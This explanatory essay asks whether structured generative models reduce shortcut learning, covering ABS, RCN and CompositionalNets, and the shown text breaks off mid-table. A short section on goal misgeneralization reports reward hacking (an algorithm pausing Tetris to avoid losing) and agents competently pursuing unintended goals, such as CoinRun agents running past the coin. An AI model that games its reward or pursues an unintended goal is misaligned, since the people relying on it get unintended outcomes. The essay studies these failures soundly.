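# Do structured generative world models reduce shortcut learning and misgeneralization?

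## Shortcut learning, generative models and world structure

An image classifier can learn to recognize cows by the pasture they usually stand on. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave three photographs of cows to a commercial image-tagging service. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another seaside picture the label closest to "cow" was "mammal". Grass is such good evidence of cows in ordinary photographs that a classifier can score well by detecting grass, but it can then fail to recognize cows where there is no grass.

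Researchers call a decision rule of this kind a shortcut. One proposed remedy is to build systems that model how their inputs are produced. An image depends on the parts and three-dimensional shapes of objects, the lighting, and which objects partly hide others. A video also depends on the laws by which the objects move. A system that modeled all this could interpret an image by finding the scene that would have produced it. The idea is old, but Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* that today's most successful vision models instead map images directly to internal representations.

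### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. Standard benchmarks miss shortcuts because engineers usually split one pool of data at random into a training set and a test set, so even accidental regularities in the training set also hold in the test set. Accuracy on such a test set is called in-distribution accuracy. To expose a shortcut, a tester needs to measure out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on data that differ systematically from the training data (a distribution shift).

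In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer predicted the answer. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right rule. People prefer shape, and that preference has to reach the network through different data or through assumptions in the model's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have taken the location shortcut.

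Core features define a label, while spurious features merely correlate with it in the training data. In a common example, the task is to detect blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the spurious feature is gender, because very few of the men are blond. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains how ordinary training leads a network to rely on such a feature. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Once gender lets the network assign 99 percent to "not blond" for nearly every man, the loss on those portraits is about 0.01, and they have almost no effect on further training. The remaining loss comes from the few exceptions, which a large network can memorize one by one, so it may never learn to detect blond hair well.

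Five kinds of shift serve as the main tests:

- In occlusion tests something covers part of the object, as a fence covers part of a cow.
- Adversarial perturbations are tiny changes to an input, often invisible to people, which an attacker computes in order to change a particular model's output.
- Natural shifts come with new cameras, hospitals, viewpoints, seasons or countries.
- Tests of spurious correlation break the link between the spurious feature and the label, for example with portraits of blond men.
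- Tests of compositional generalization present unseen combinations of familiar elements, such as a penguin in the desert when every penguin in the training data stood in snow.

Success on one kind of test does not guarantee success on another. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that making a model robust to adversarial perturbations does not make it robust to natural shifts.

A natural shift that looks slight can greatly increase a model's errors. Beery and colleagues trained a network that was standard in 2018 on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. It misclassified 19 percent of the animals at the ten locations from the training data and 41 percent at nine new locations in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8 percent at the original locations and 20 percent at the new ones, so the surroundings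 matter a great deal. But the error rate still more than doubled at the new locations. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle probably account for some of that increase, and a rectangular crop still includes a little of the background.

Many studies report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all groups defined by label and spurious feature, because average accuracy can hide a shortcut. Suppose a classifier gets 970 of 1,000 portraits right, but only 8 of the 20 portraits of blond men, its worst group. Its average accuracy is 97 percent and its worst-group accuracy is 40 percent.

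Effective robustness accounts for the tendency of models with higher in-distribution accuracy to also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Researchers plot out-of-distribution against in-distribution accuracy for many ordinary models, fit a line, and measure how far a new model lies above it. If models with 90 percent in-distribution accuracy typically reach 70 percent on the shifted data, a new model that scores 90 and 76 has six points of effective robustness. A model that scores 95 and 75 has none if the line predicts 75 for it.

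### Two ways to classify

A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. Nearly all the networks described so far are of this type. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of an input given a label, together with p(y), how common each label is. It then classifies by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all labels, which makes the results add up to one.

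An example with two labels and invented numbers shows the rule at work. Suppose a collection of photographs contains only cows and camels, in these proportions:

| | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all photographs | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance of sand in the background | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Chance that no hump is visible | 0.98 | 0.10 |

A new photograph shows an animal on sand with no visible hump. If background and hump vary independently within each kind of animal, the probability of such a picture is 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 for a cow and 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.090 for a camel. Multiplying these by the animals' shares, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.0392 and 0.0180. The probability that the animal is a cow is 0.0392 / (0.0392 + 0.0180), or about 69 percent. A rule based on the background alone would put that probability at 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.18), or about 18 percent, and classify the animal as a camel.

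A discriminative classifier that used both features could reach the same 69 percent. The case for generative training is that a model of the whole picture cannot easily leave the hump out. But the background still lowers the probability of "cow", because the model has learned that cows rarely stand on sand, which is misleading on a beach full of cows. If the designer builds in the assumption that any animal can stand on any ground, the background drops out of the comparison and the probability of "cow" rises to 0.784 / (0.784 + 0.020), about 98 percent. A structured generative model is one whose form includes assumptions of this kind about how scenes are put together, such as assumptions about parts, separate objects, occluders or three-dimensional shape.

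### Analysis by synthesis

With only two labels, a program can try both. A structured model has many more unknowns, such as which objects are present, where they are, how they face the camera, and which objects hide others. If z is one complete set of these causes, Bayes' rule still applies, with p(z|x) proportional to p(x|z) p(z), so a good interpretation must both reproduce the image x and be plausible in itself. There are too many possible values of z to check them all. Analysis by synthesis instead searches by proposing some causes, generating the image they would produce, comparing it with the actual image, and keeping, revising or dropping the proposal.

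Yuille and Kersten's *Vision as Bayesian inference* (2006) illustrates the idea with an image in which a black bar crosses what looks like a B. The same pixels could come from several loose fragments that happen to line up with the bar. A model that can generate letters, bars and fragments assigns a higher probability to a B behind a bar, because such a precise alignment would be an unlikely accident. If the bar is invisible against a white page, fragments become the better explanation. Occlusion thus needs no special treatment as long as the model includes things that occlude. In their account, fast detectors of edges and familiar patterns propose interpretations, which the generative model then tests. In one photograph, a detector proposed a face in the bark of a tree, and the generative model rejected it because a model of bark explained those pixels better.

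The idea goes back to the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who in 1867 described seeing as unconscious inference from sensations to their causes. *Analysis by Synthesis* (Bever and Poeppel, 2010) traces the modern version to work on speech by Morris Halle and Kenneth Stevens in 1959. In their account, a listener extracts a rough skeleton from the sound, uses the rules of the language to derive a full candidate utterance, and accepts the candidate if it matches. A 1970 experiment described in Mumford's *Pattern Theory* shows why a listener might need this. A noise replaced the first sound of a word ending in "eel". Listeners heard "heel" if the sentence went on to mention a shoe and "wheel" if it mentioned a car, and did not notice that anything was missing. The mathematician Ulf Grenander, who titled the first volume of his lectures on pattern theory *Pattern Synthesis* (1976), urged testing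 a model by drawing random samples from it and seeing how closely they resemble the real thing. This test remains useful. Yuille and Kersten later connected this line of work to the computer vision of their day, when programs could parse photographs containing text and faces.

### The hypothesis and its two main arguments

The hypothesis is that systems that model how inputs arise, and answer by inverting that model, rely less on shortcuts than discriminative systems trained on the same data.

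One argument that generative models reduce shortcut learning is that they must account for the whole input. Li and colleagues argue that a discriminative classifier can lower its training loss with a few spurious features and stop there, whereas a model of p(x|y) must also learn the core features. It can then weight each feature by how consistently it occurs with the label. This argument is plausible but limited, because a core feature that covers only a few pixels contributes little to a loss that counts all of them. A model may therefore reproduce fur and grass well but represent a camel's hump poorly. Geirhos and colleagues also caution that learning to generate data forces a network to model every variation in them, but does not by itself yield representations useful for other tasks, let alone generalization to shifted data.

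The other argument concerns the direction of cause and effect. When someone writes the digit 7, the intention to write a 7 causes the marks on the paper. A classifier works backwards, from marks to intention. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the forward direction is more stable, because the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect usually does not depend on how often each cause occurs. People write a 7 the same way whether sevens are common or rare. They therefore advise modeling p(x|y) first and then applying Bayes' rule. If the classifier in the cow and camel example moves to a region where the two animals are equally common, the values 0.049 and 0.090 stay the same and only the shares of each animal change, so the probability of "cow" drops from 69 to 35 percent. In a discriminative classifier, everything learned depends on the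 old shares.

Predicting an effect from its cause can also take a simpler function than predicting the cause from the effect. If a cause is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the effect is the cause plus noise uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, the average effect for a given cause is a straight line. The average cause for a given effect follows the same line in the middle but bends near both ends, because no cause lies below 0 or above 1. Changing the range of causes would change where it bends.

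Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, extend the argument to observations outside the training data. A simple forward function can have a complicated inverse. For example, x + sin(x) is easy to compute, but its inverse can't be written in elementary functions. In other cases a tiny change in the effect produces a huge change in the inferred cause, which is one reason they connect the argument to adversarial perturbations. They propose searching for the cause with a program that, given a correct forward model and a finite set of causes, tries each cause until one reproduces the observation. This works equally well for observations unlike any in training. To classify a picture of a cat, the program would render a library of objects from every angle until one matched.

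That guarantee depends on having the correct forward model and knowing every cause it applies to, and Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that learning such a model may be hard. They also acknowledge that many inverse problems are easy, especially when the task requires only a coarse property of the cause, such as a class label. Much of image classification requires only such a label.

When applied to labels, the stability argument covers a change in how common cows are. But when cows move to the beach, p(x|cow) changes, and the argument assumes that it stays fixed. To extend the argument to this case, we have to treat the animal and its surroundings as separate causes, and the rendering of both into pixels as the stable mechanism. So the causal argument favours structured generative models much more than it favours generative classifiers in general.

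### Three ingredients

The hypothesis combines a generative training objective, explicit structure, and search at test time. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

A generative objective rewards a model for assigning high probability to its training inputs or for reproducing them. An image generator trained on millions of pictures has this kind of objective, even though its designers may not have built in anything about objects or depth. When it is used as a classifier, it compares a handful of labels and does not search for other causes of the image.

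Explicit structure is whatever the designers fix in advance about the form of the world. Purely discriminative models can have it too, and the convolutional network in the star-and-moon task has a little. In generative models it often takes the form of slots, parts of the internal description that each stand for one object or concept. A decoder turns this description into an image, and an encoder does the reverse. Brady and colleagues prove for one class of composed images that the necessary structural assumptions are simple to impose on a decoder but generally infeasible to impose directly on an encoder.

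Search at test time means adjusting the inferred causes for each new input until the model reproduces it. A model that has learned to generate can skip this search if an encoder trained alongside the decoder infers the causes in one pass. Yuille and Kersten stress that Bayesian inference does not require analysis by synthesis, and they allow strong proposals to be accepted without a check. Conversely, a program that searches over the settings of a hand-written graphics engine has structure and uses search, but it has not learned to generate anything.

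If a new system differs from a discriminative one in all three respects and does better under occlusion, we cannot tell from that result which difference helped. The extra computation used for search might have helped a discriminative system too.

The term "world model" is also ambiguous. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it used for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict actions along with observations. In the narrower sense, a world model predicts how an environment changes, often as a result of an agent's actions. Such a model usually has a generative or at least a predictive objective, but that doesn't mean the model contains anything like objects or physical laws.

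### Wrong labels and wrong goals

An agent that acts can fail even when it describes the world correctly. Suppose engineers train a robot to drive cows into a shed, and the shed is at the north end of every training field. They then put the robot in a field with the shed at the south end. If it mistakes a brown cow for a boulder and leaves it behind, it has made a labeling error. If it heads for the shed but gets stuck in a ditch, it has failed in competence. If it smoothly drives the whole herd to the north fence and holds it there, it has perceived the field correctly and acted skillfully, but pursued the wrong goal. This last failure is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. Agents trained on the video game CoinRun failed in a similar way when experimenters moved the coin and the agents ran past it to the end of the level.

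Goal misgeneralization closely resembles shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcut failures as failures to generalize in the intended direction, and the robot's "go north" fitted the training fields just as location fitted the stars and moons. They also count reward hacking as shortcut learning, giving the example of an algorithm that paused a game of Tetris to avoid losing. But the Tetris reward had a loophole. The robot's reward could have been flawless, given only for cows in the shed, and its training would still have been consistent with both going north and getting cows into the shed.

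Better perception does not determine which of those goals the robot learns. A structured model of the field would represent the shed and the north fence separately and place both correctly wherever they stood, but heading for either one earned the same reward during training. A good model of the field may even help the robot take the cows to the wrong place more efficiently. The separate representation of the shed does give a designer something definite to which they could try to tie the objective.

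## Analysis by synthesis on handwritten digits

By 2018, ordinary neural networks correctly classified about 99 percent of the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits that many researchers considered too easy. Yet adversarial perturbations could make such a network misclassify most of the digits. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, tried to remove this weakness with a model named ABS, for "analysis by synthesis". ABS has a generative training objective and searches for causes at test time, but it has very little explicit structure. The only structure built in is a separate model for each of the ten digits, with nothing about pen strokes or loops.

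### How ABS classifies a digit

ABS consists of ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit, each trained only on images of that digit. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called latent variables, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from them. Each autoencoder in ABS uses eight latent variables. The encoder and decoder are trained together to reconstruct images accurately, and training also pulls the latent variables towards a bell curve centred on zero, so typical sevens tend to lie near the centre and unusual ones farther out.

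To compute p(x|y) exactly, a program would have to add up the contributions of all possible latent lists. A variational autoencoder instead provides a lower bound on the logarithm of p(x|y). At test time, ABS looks for the latent list z that makes this bound as high as possible for each digit y. Leaving out constants, the score of digit y for image x is

score(y) = max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − ‖z‖² / 2 ]

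Here G_y(z) is the image that the decoder for digit y produces from z, the double bars stand for straight-line distance, and σ sets the amount of pixel noise in the model. The first term penalizes a poor match with the image, and the second penalizes unusual latent variables. ABS picks the digit with the highest score.

The encoder supplies z during training, but Schott and colleagues discard the encoder at test time because it is a neural network that an attacker could fool. Instead, ABS scores 8,000 random points in each digit's latent space, takes the best one, and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. Across ten digits, it scores 80,000 candidate reconstructions before gradient descent starts. Random sampling can cover eight dimensions tolerably well but would fail in hundreds.

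ABS also has an unusual rule for confidence. An ordinary classifier divides each label's score by the total, so it can be very confident about an image that fits every label terribly, as long as one fits slightly less terribly. ABS first adds a small constant η to every digit's likelihood:

confidence(y) = (L_y + η) / (sum of L_c + η over all digits c)

where L_y is the digit's score after rescaling and exponentiation. Suppose η is 0.001. For a clear digit with a likelihood of 0.1 under the right model and almost zero under the others, the confidence is 0.101 / 0.110, or about 92 percent. For a patch of noise, the best digit might have a likelihood of 0.000001 and the others a thousandth of that. Without η the confidence would be 99 percent, but with it every digit gets about 10 percent.

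Schott and colleagues tested this rule by starting from noise and adjusting the image to make each model as confident as possible that it showed a particular digit. The ordinary network and an adversarially trained one reached 90 percent confidence on unrecognizable images, but ABS did not. Adding the constant to an ordinary network did not help, so the rule works only with scores that fall when an image doesn't look like any digit.

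### A guaranteed margin

Because ABS compares distances, Schott and colleagues could prove that small enough perturbations never change its answer. The proof is simplest without the penalty on unusual latent variables, so that ABS just picks the digit whose best reconstruction lies closest to the image. Suppose the true digit's best reconstruction is at distance d_y from the image, and the nearest rival's is at distance d_c. An attacker then moves the image by a distance ε. The true digit's old reconstruction is still available, and it now lies at most d_y + ε away. Every rival reconstruction was at least d_c away and is still at least d_c − ε away. The answer therefore stays the same as long as

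d_y + ε < d_c − ε, which means ε < (d_c − d_y) / 2.

If an image is 2 away from the true digit and 6 away from the nearest rival, the guaranteed margin is 2. A perturbation of size 1.5 leaves the image at most 3.5 away from the true digit and at least 4.5 away from every rival. The guarantee no longer holds at size 2, because both distances could then be 4.

The full bound adds the latent penalty. It charges the true digit for the list z that ABS selected for the clean image. For rivals it makes the pessimistic assumption that their closest reconstruction comes from the centre of the latent space, where the penalty is zero. The condition becomes

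(d_y + ε)² + σ²‖z‖² < (d_c − ε)²

where d_y is now the distance to the reconstruction from that particular z. Solving for ε gives

ε < (d_c − d_y) / 2 − σ²‖z‖² / (2(d_c + d_y)).

An oddly written digit therefore has a smaller guaranteed margin than a typical one at the same distances. If σ²‖z‖² is 4 in the example, the correction is 4/16, which reduces the margin from 2 to 1.75.

The proof assumes that the search finds the closest reconstruction each rival can produce. If it misses a closer one, the real margin is smaller than the calculated one. Schott and colleagues think their estimates are very tight because the latent space is small and smooth. Averaged over the MNIST test images, the guaranteed margin was 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier adversarially trained network by Hein and Andriushchenko. Neither margin is large, because turning a single pixel from black to white moves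 an image by a distance of 1.

The simple version of the proof doesn't require a learned model, so a program that looks up the most similar training image has the same kind of guarantee. But generative training can increase the gap between d_y and d_c when the model of sevens produces a good match for an unfamiliar seven and the other models produce only poor ones.

### Results under attack

Schott and colleagues measured perturbations in three ways: by straight-line distance (L2), by the largest change to any one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 (L∞), and by the number of changed pixels (L0). Their main comparison was with a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarially perturbed images. At the time, this training was the only kind of defence that had held up well under independent attacks.

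Each pair of numbers in the table gives the median size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the model, then the model's accuracy against perturbations no larger than 1.5 in L2, 0.3 in L∞ or 12 pixels in L0.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | L2 | L∞ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
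| Most similar training image | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Madry and colleagues | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| ABS, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

ABS did much better than the network of Madry and colleagues on L2 and L0, but much worse on L∞, the measure used to train that network. The version of ABS that first rounds every pixel to black or white had the highest median on L∞. It was less accurate than the Madry network at the limit of 0.3, which that network was trained for, but would have been more accurate at 0.35.

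The simpler models in the table explain part of this success. Rounding alone raised an ordinary network's L∞ median from 0.08 to 0.34, because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. Rounding would not work on photographs. Looking up the most similar training image gave a slightly higher L2 median than adversarial training did, so comparing distances provides some robustness without any learning. The ten learned models raised the L2 median from 1.5 to 2.3 and also made fewer errors on clean digits. The comparison includes no version of ABS that keeps its encoder at test time, so we can't tell how much the search contributed.

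Measured robustness also depends on which attacks researchers try, since a better one may be found later. Schott and colleagues used attacks that follow a model's gradients or estimates of them, attacks that use only its final decisions, perturbations computed on a different model, random noise, and an attack designed specifically against ABS. For each image, they counted the most successful attack. Using many kinds of attack mattered a great deal for the Madry network, whose L2 median was above 5 in its original evaluation but fell to 1.4 under an attack that used only its decisions. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the search in ABS prevents attackers from computing gradients directly, which might have given it an unfair advantage. The proof avoids this problem, but the robustness it guarantees is much lower than the 2.3 in the table.

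The perturbations that fooled the ordinary network were almost invisible, and those that fooled the Madry network were visible but made little sense to a human viewer. When an attack fooled ABS, the altered image often looked like something between the original digit and the digit ABS classified it as. This is expected, because an attacker can raise another digit's score only by making the image more like something that digit's decoder can produce.

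### Comparison with human judgments

Schott and colleagues judged the look of these images by eye. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, ran a formal experiment with human participants. They took nine MNIST models, including ABS, and created images on which two models disagreed. A program started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until, for example, one model confidently detected a 7 but no 3 and the other confidently detected a 3 but no 7. At least one model must be wrong about such an image, and human judgments can show which. Thirty people viewed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test digits, and rated how likely each digit from 0 to 9 was to be present in each image.

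Of the nine models, ABS predicted these ratings best. When two discriminative networks disagreed, the image usually looked meaningless to people, but when a discriminative network disagreed with ABS, the image was almost always recognizable as the digit ABS had detected. To check whether using ten separate networks could explain ABS's advantage, Golan and colleagues trained ten discriminative networks, one per digit. These agreed with people no better than a single network did.

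The second-best model was a much cruder generative model, which scores an image by its pixel-by-pixel closeness to the training examples of each digit. This result and those for looking up similar images suggest that plain pixel distance works unusually well on MNIST. ABS was also worse than the discriminative networks at predicting how people rated ordinary digits. No model predicted a participant's ratings as well as the other participants' ratings did.

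Golan and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and horses. They left ABS out because it had failed to scale to these images. The crude pixel-distance model dropped from second place to last. The best predictor of human ratings was a joint energy model, a single network trained both to classify images and to model their distribution. But on only the images made so that the models would disagree, its lead over adversarially trained networks was not statistically significant. According to *Your Classifier Can Do More*, from 2025, joint energy models remain far less robust than adversarially trained networks.

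### Why photographs were harder

In a preliminary test by Schott and colleagues, ABS classified only 54 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) investigated why generative classifiers did so poorly on photographs in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. They used an invertible network, a different kind of generative model that computes likelihoods exactly. Trained on likelihood alone, it showed the same gap, with 97 percent accuracy on MNIST and 57 percent on CIFAR-10. Adding a training term that rewarded correct labels raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 83 percent but made the likelihoods somewhat worse.

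Their explanation is easiest to follow if we think of a generative model as a way to compress files, where a higher likelihood means a shorter file. Knowing which of ten labels applies can save at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits per image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which take more than 10,000 bits in total at roughly 3.5 bits each. A model that ignores the label therefore produces a file about 0.03 percent longer. Almost all of the training signal comes from textures, lighting and backgrounds.

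The same imbalance can distort the comparison between labels. By Fetaya and colleagues' formula, an advantage of about 20 bits is enough for 99.999 percent confidence in one label out of ten. Suppose a cat model and a dog model are compared on a picture of a cat in front of foliage, and the cat itself favours the cat model by 15 bits. If the foliage takes 8,000 bits and the dog model happens to need half a percent fewer, it gains 40 bits and wins by 25. Separate models for each label, as in ABS, are particularly prone to this error. In a single model that receives the label as an input, most of the bits needed for the foliage should be the same for every label and cancel out.

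To check that background detail was the cause, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits were as easy to tell apart as before, and with the extra training term the model still classified 98 percent of them correctly. But its likelihoods now followed the same pattern as on CIFAR-10.

They had tested that behaviour by blending pairs of images from different classes. A good model should assign a low likelihood to a half-and-half blend of a cat and a truck. For MNIST, the likelihood dropped partway between the two originals, and every blend passed as a real image in only 0.5 percent of pairs. For CIFAR-10, every blend passed in all 1,179 pairs, although the same threshold rejected about a fifth of the genuine test photographs. On average, these blends had slightly higher likelihoods than the real images. An attacker can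 exploit this by moving from one class to another without passing through images to which the model assigns a low likelihood. One attack designed to evade detection in this way failed on every MNIST image and succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.

A better fit to the data would not necessarily solve the problem. Fetaya and colleagues constructed a mathematical example in which a generative classifier matches the true distribution almost perfectly, yet an attacker can fool it on about half of all inputs without detection. A few members of class A lie inside a ball, and the rest lie in a thin shell around it. Class B has even fewer members in the ball, and the rest are far away. The model is exact for class B but spreads class A evenly over the ball and shell. In high dimensions, nearly all of that volume is in the shell. With 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and a shell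 a tenth as thick as the ball's radius, the model gives the ball less than one part in 10³² of class A's probability. It therefore assigns everything in the ball to class B. This error hardly affects the model's fit because so few data points lie in the ball, but an attacker can move any point from the shell into the ball with a small step.

This rules out a general guarantee that good generative models are robust. It does not contradict the guarantee for ABS, which is calculated for each image and is large only where the classes are well separated.

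In 2020, Ju and Wagner proposed E-ABS, an extension of ABS to more complex images. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a Berkeley thesis, describes another obstacle, called out-of-domain reconstruction. A decoder powerful enough to reproduce varied photographs can also produce images unlike any it was trained on. In the margin proof, if the dog decoder can produce a passable image of a cat, d_c shrinks towards d_y and the guarantee disappears. The thesis reports a remedy that, combined with other changes, extended robust classification from simple digits to structured colour images. For CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it also replaces the usual measure of similarity between an image and its reconstruction, and reports significant improvements.

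### Generative classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The experiments with ABS and its early relatives are now dated. As late as 2021, Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues noted in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* that most demonstrations of the approach had used simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR. Since then, researchers have adapted large image generators to the task, including diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Recent systems for ImageNet replace the separate model for each label with one network that takes the label as an input. They must still evaluate the image once for every candidate label, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of labels.

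Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, used a generator that converts an image into a sequence of discrete codes, called tokens, and predicts them from coarse to fine. To save computation, their system rules out most labels using only the first 55 of 680 tokens. On 100 ImageNet categories, its accuracy came within one percentage point of a diffusion-based classifier's with 89 times less computation, though it was less robust to distribution shift. Chen and colleagues suspected, as Fetaya and colleagues had argued, that likelihood training still made too little use of the label, so they added a second training stage that contrasts right labels with wrong ones.

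By 2026, generative classifiers had nearly matched discriminative ones on ordinary accuracy. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) used a generator that can predict an image's tokens in any order, and averaged its scores over many random orders. With a single order, the classification depended mostly on a few parts of the object, while averaging brought in more of its overall shape. The largest model classified 81.3 percent of ImageNet test images correctly, against 82.7 percent for a comparable version of DINOv2, a strong discriminative system. It was more accurate than DINOv2 on sketches (45.9 against 35.4 percent) and on images with added random noise (65.2 against 50.0 percent), but less accurate on unaltered photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (23.3 against 34.5 percent).

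These gains on shifted images do not restore ABS's protection against deliberate attacks. The proof of ABS's margin depends on its score changing only gradually as the image changes. Chen and colleagues found that token-based scores can be much less stable. When they added slight noise to an image's internal description, the decoded picture looked almost identical, but 69 percent of its tokens changed and its likelihood shifted noticeably. Averaging over several noisy copies improved their system's accuracy but does not guarantee a margin as ABS does.

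## Part-based models of partly hidden objects

ABS matches an image against complete digits, so it cannot represent a partly covered digit. A model that builds objects from parts could match the visible parts and attribute the rest to whatever covers the object. Researchers applied this idea first to distorted letters and later to photographs of vehicles.

### Letters in CAPTCHAs

Dileep George and his colleagues at the company Vicarious introduced the Recursive Cortical Network, or RCN, in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (2017). RCN is a generative model of shapes, with many structural assumptions taken from neuroscience. It builds a letter hierarchically, combining short pieces of contour into larger pieces and those into the letter. Links between neighbouring pieces keep them joined when the letter bends. A separate component models surfaces, so RCN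 can still recognize a shape with an unusual colour or texture.

To interpret an image, RCN passes messages up and down the hierarchy until it settles on one explanation of the whole scene. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) gives the example of strokes that look like an "m" but belong to the letters "un". The upward pass detects the "m", and the downward pass then removes the support for it because "u" and "n" explain the same strokes better in context. This procedure is a form of analysis by synthesis. No theorem guarantees that it finds even an approximately correct answer. RCN can also work out which of two overlapping shapes is in front and recover the hidden edges of the other. This step made it more accurate on overlapping objects.

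The best-known test used CAPTCHAs, the warped-text puzzles that websites use to block automated programs. According to Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), one RCN model solved 66.6 percent of Google's reCAPTCHA puzzles and between 57 and 65 percent of three other kinds. A CAPTCHA counts as ineffective once a program can solve 1 percent of its puzzles. Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular 'I Am Not a Robot' Tests* (2017) reports that people solve 87.4 percent of the reCAPTCHA puzzles.

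RCN needed only five training examples per character for this, according to Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do*. The original paper by George and his colleagues, as quoted in Simanaitis's *GOTCHA, CAPTCHA!* (2017), reports that a convolutional network needed a training set 50,000 times larger. On a separate benchmark of text in photographs, RCN outperformed deep networks while using 300 times less data.

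The convolutional network also relied on something close to a shortcut. When the experimenters slightly changed the spacing between letters, its accuracy fell sharply, while RCN remained accurate. But RCN combines a generative objective, explicit structure and iterative inference, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped. RCN's designers also supplied it with much of the knowledge that the convolutional network had to learn from examples.

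### How a CompositionalNet scores an image

Contours are very useful for recognizing letters, but photographs also contain textures, shadows and cluttered backgrounds. CompositionalNets use an ordinary convolutional network to process these and build a generative model on top of it. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, He and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, and a longer article of the same name (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested it more widely.

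The convolutional network, called the backbone, is an image classifier without its final layers. It turns an image into a coarse grid and gives each position i a feature vector f_i, a list of numbers that describes the image patch around it. The vectors are scaled to length 1, so only their direction matters.

Next comes a dictionary of typical feature vectors μ_k, which the researchers first obtain by clustering the vectors from the training images. Many of these clusters correspond to recognizable parts, such as the top of a bicycle wheel or the side of a school bus. Each cluster has a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions:

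p(f_i | k) = exp(σ μ_k · f_i) / Z

The product μ_k · f_i is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, Z is a constant, and σ sets how quickly the probability falls as the angle grows. Kortylewski and colleagues fix σ at 30, so raising the cosine from 0.7 to 0.9 multiplies the probability by e⁶, or about 400, which lets the clusters work as part detectors.

Each class has four templates, which specify the parts to expect at each position. A template for cars seen from the side would give wheels a high weight at the lower left and lower right. The templates come from clustering the training images by their pattern of parts, and for cars, buses and bicycles each one turned out to cover a particular range of viewing directions. If α_{i,k} is the weight of part k at position i, the likelihood of the whole grid F for class y and template m is

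p(F | y, m) = product over i of [ sum over k of α_{i,k} p(f_i | k) ].

Because this is a product, a single very improbable position can ruin the score of the correct class. The occluder model prevents that. Kortylewski and colleagues collected photographs that contained none of the target objects and learned five mixtures of parts from them, some of which fit plain patches and others textured ones. These mixtures have no spatial layout, so they make the same predictions at every position. Let E_i be the logarithm of the likelihood at position i under the object template, and O_i the same under the best-fitting occluder mixture, each adjusted for a fixed prior probability that the position is visible or hidden. The final score is

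score(y) = max over m of [ sum over i of max(E_i, O_i) ].

Suppose a shrub hides the rear wheel of a car, and the grid has only three positions. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Position | Car template | Bus template | Occluder model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen | −1 | −2.5 | −3 |
| Front wheel | −1 | −2.5 | −3 |
| Shrub | −9 | −2.5 | −3 |

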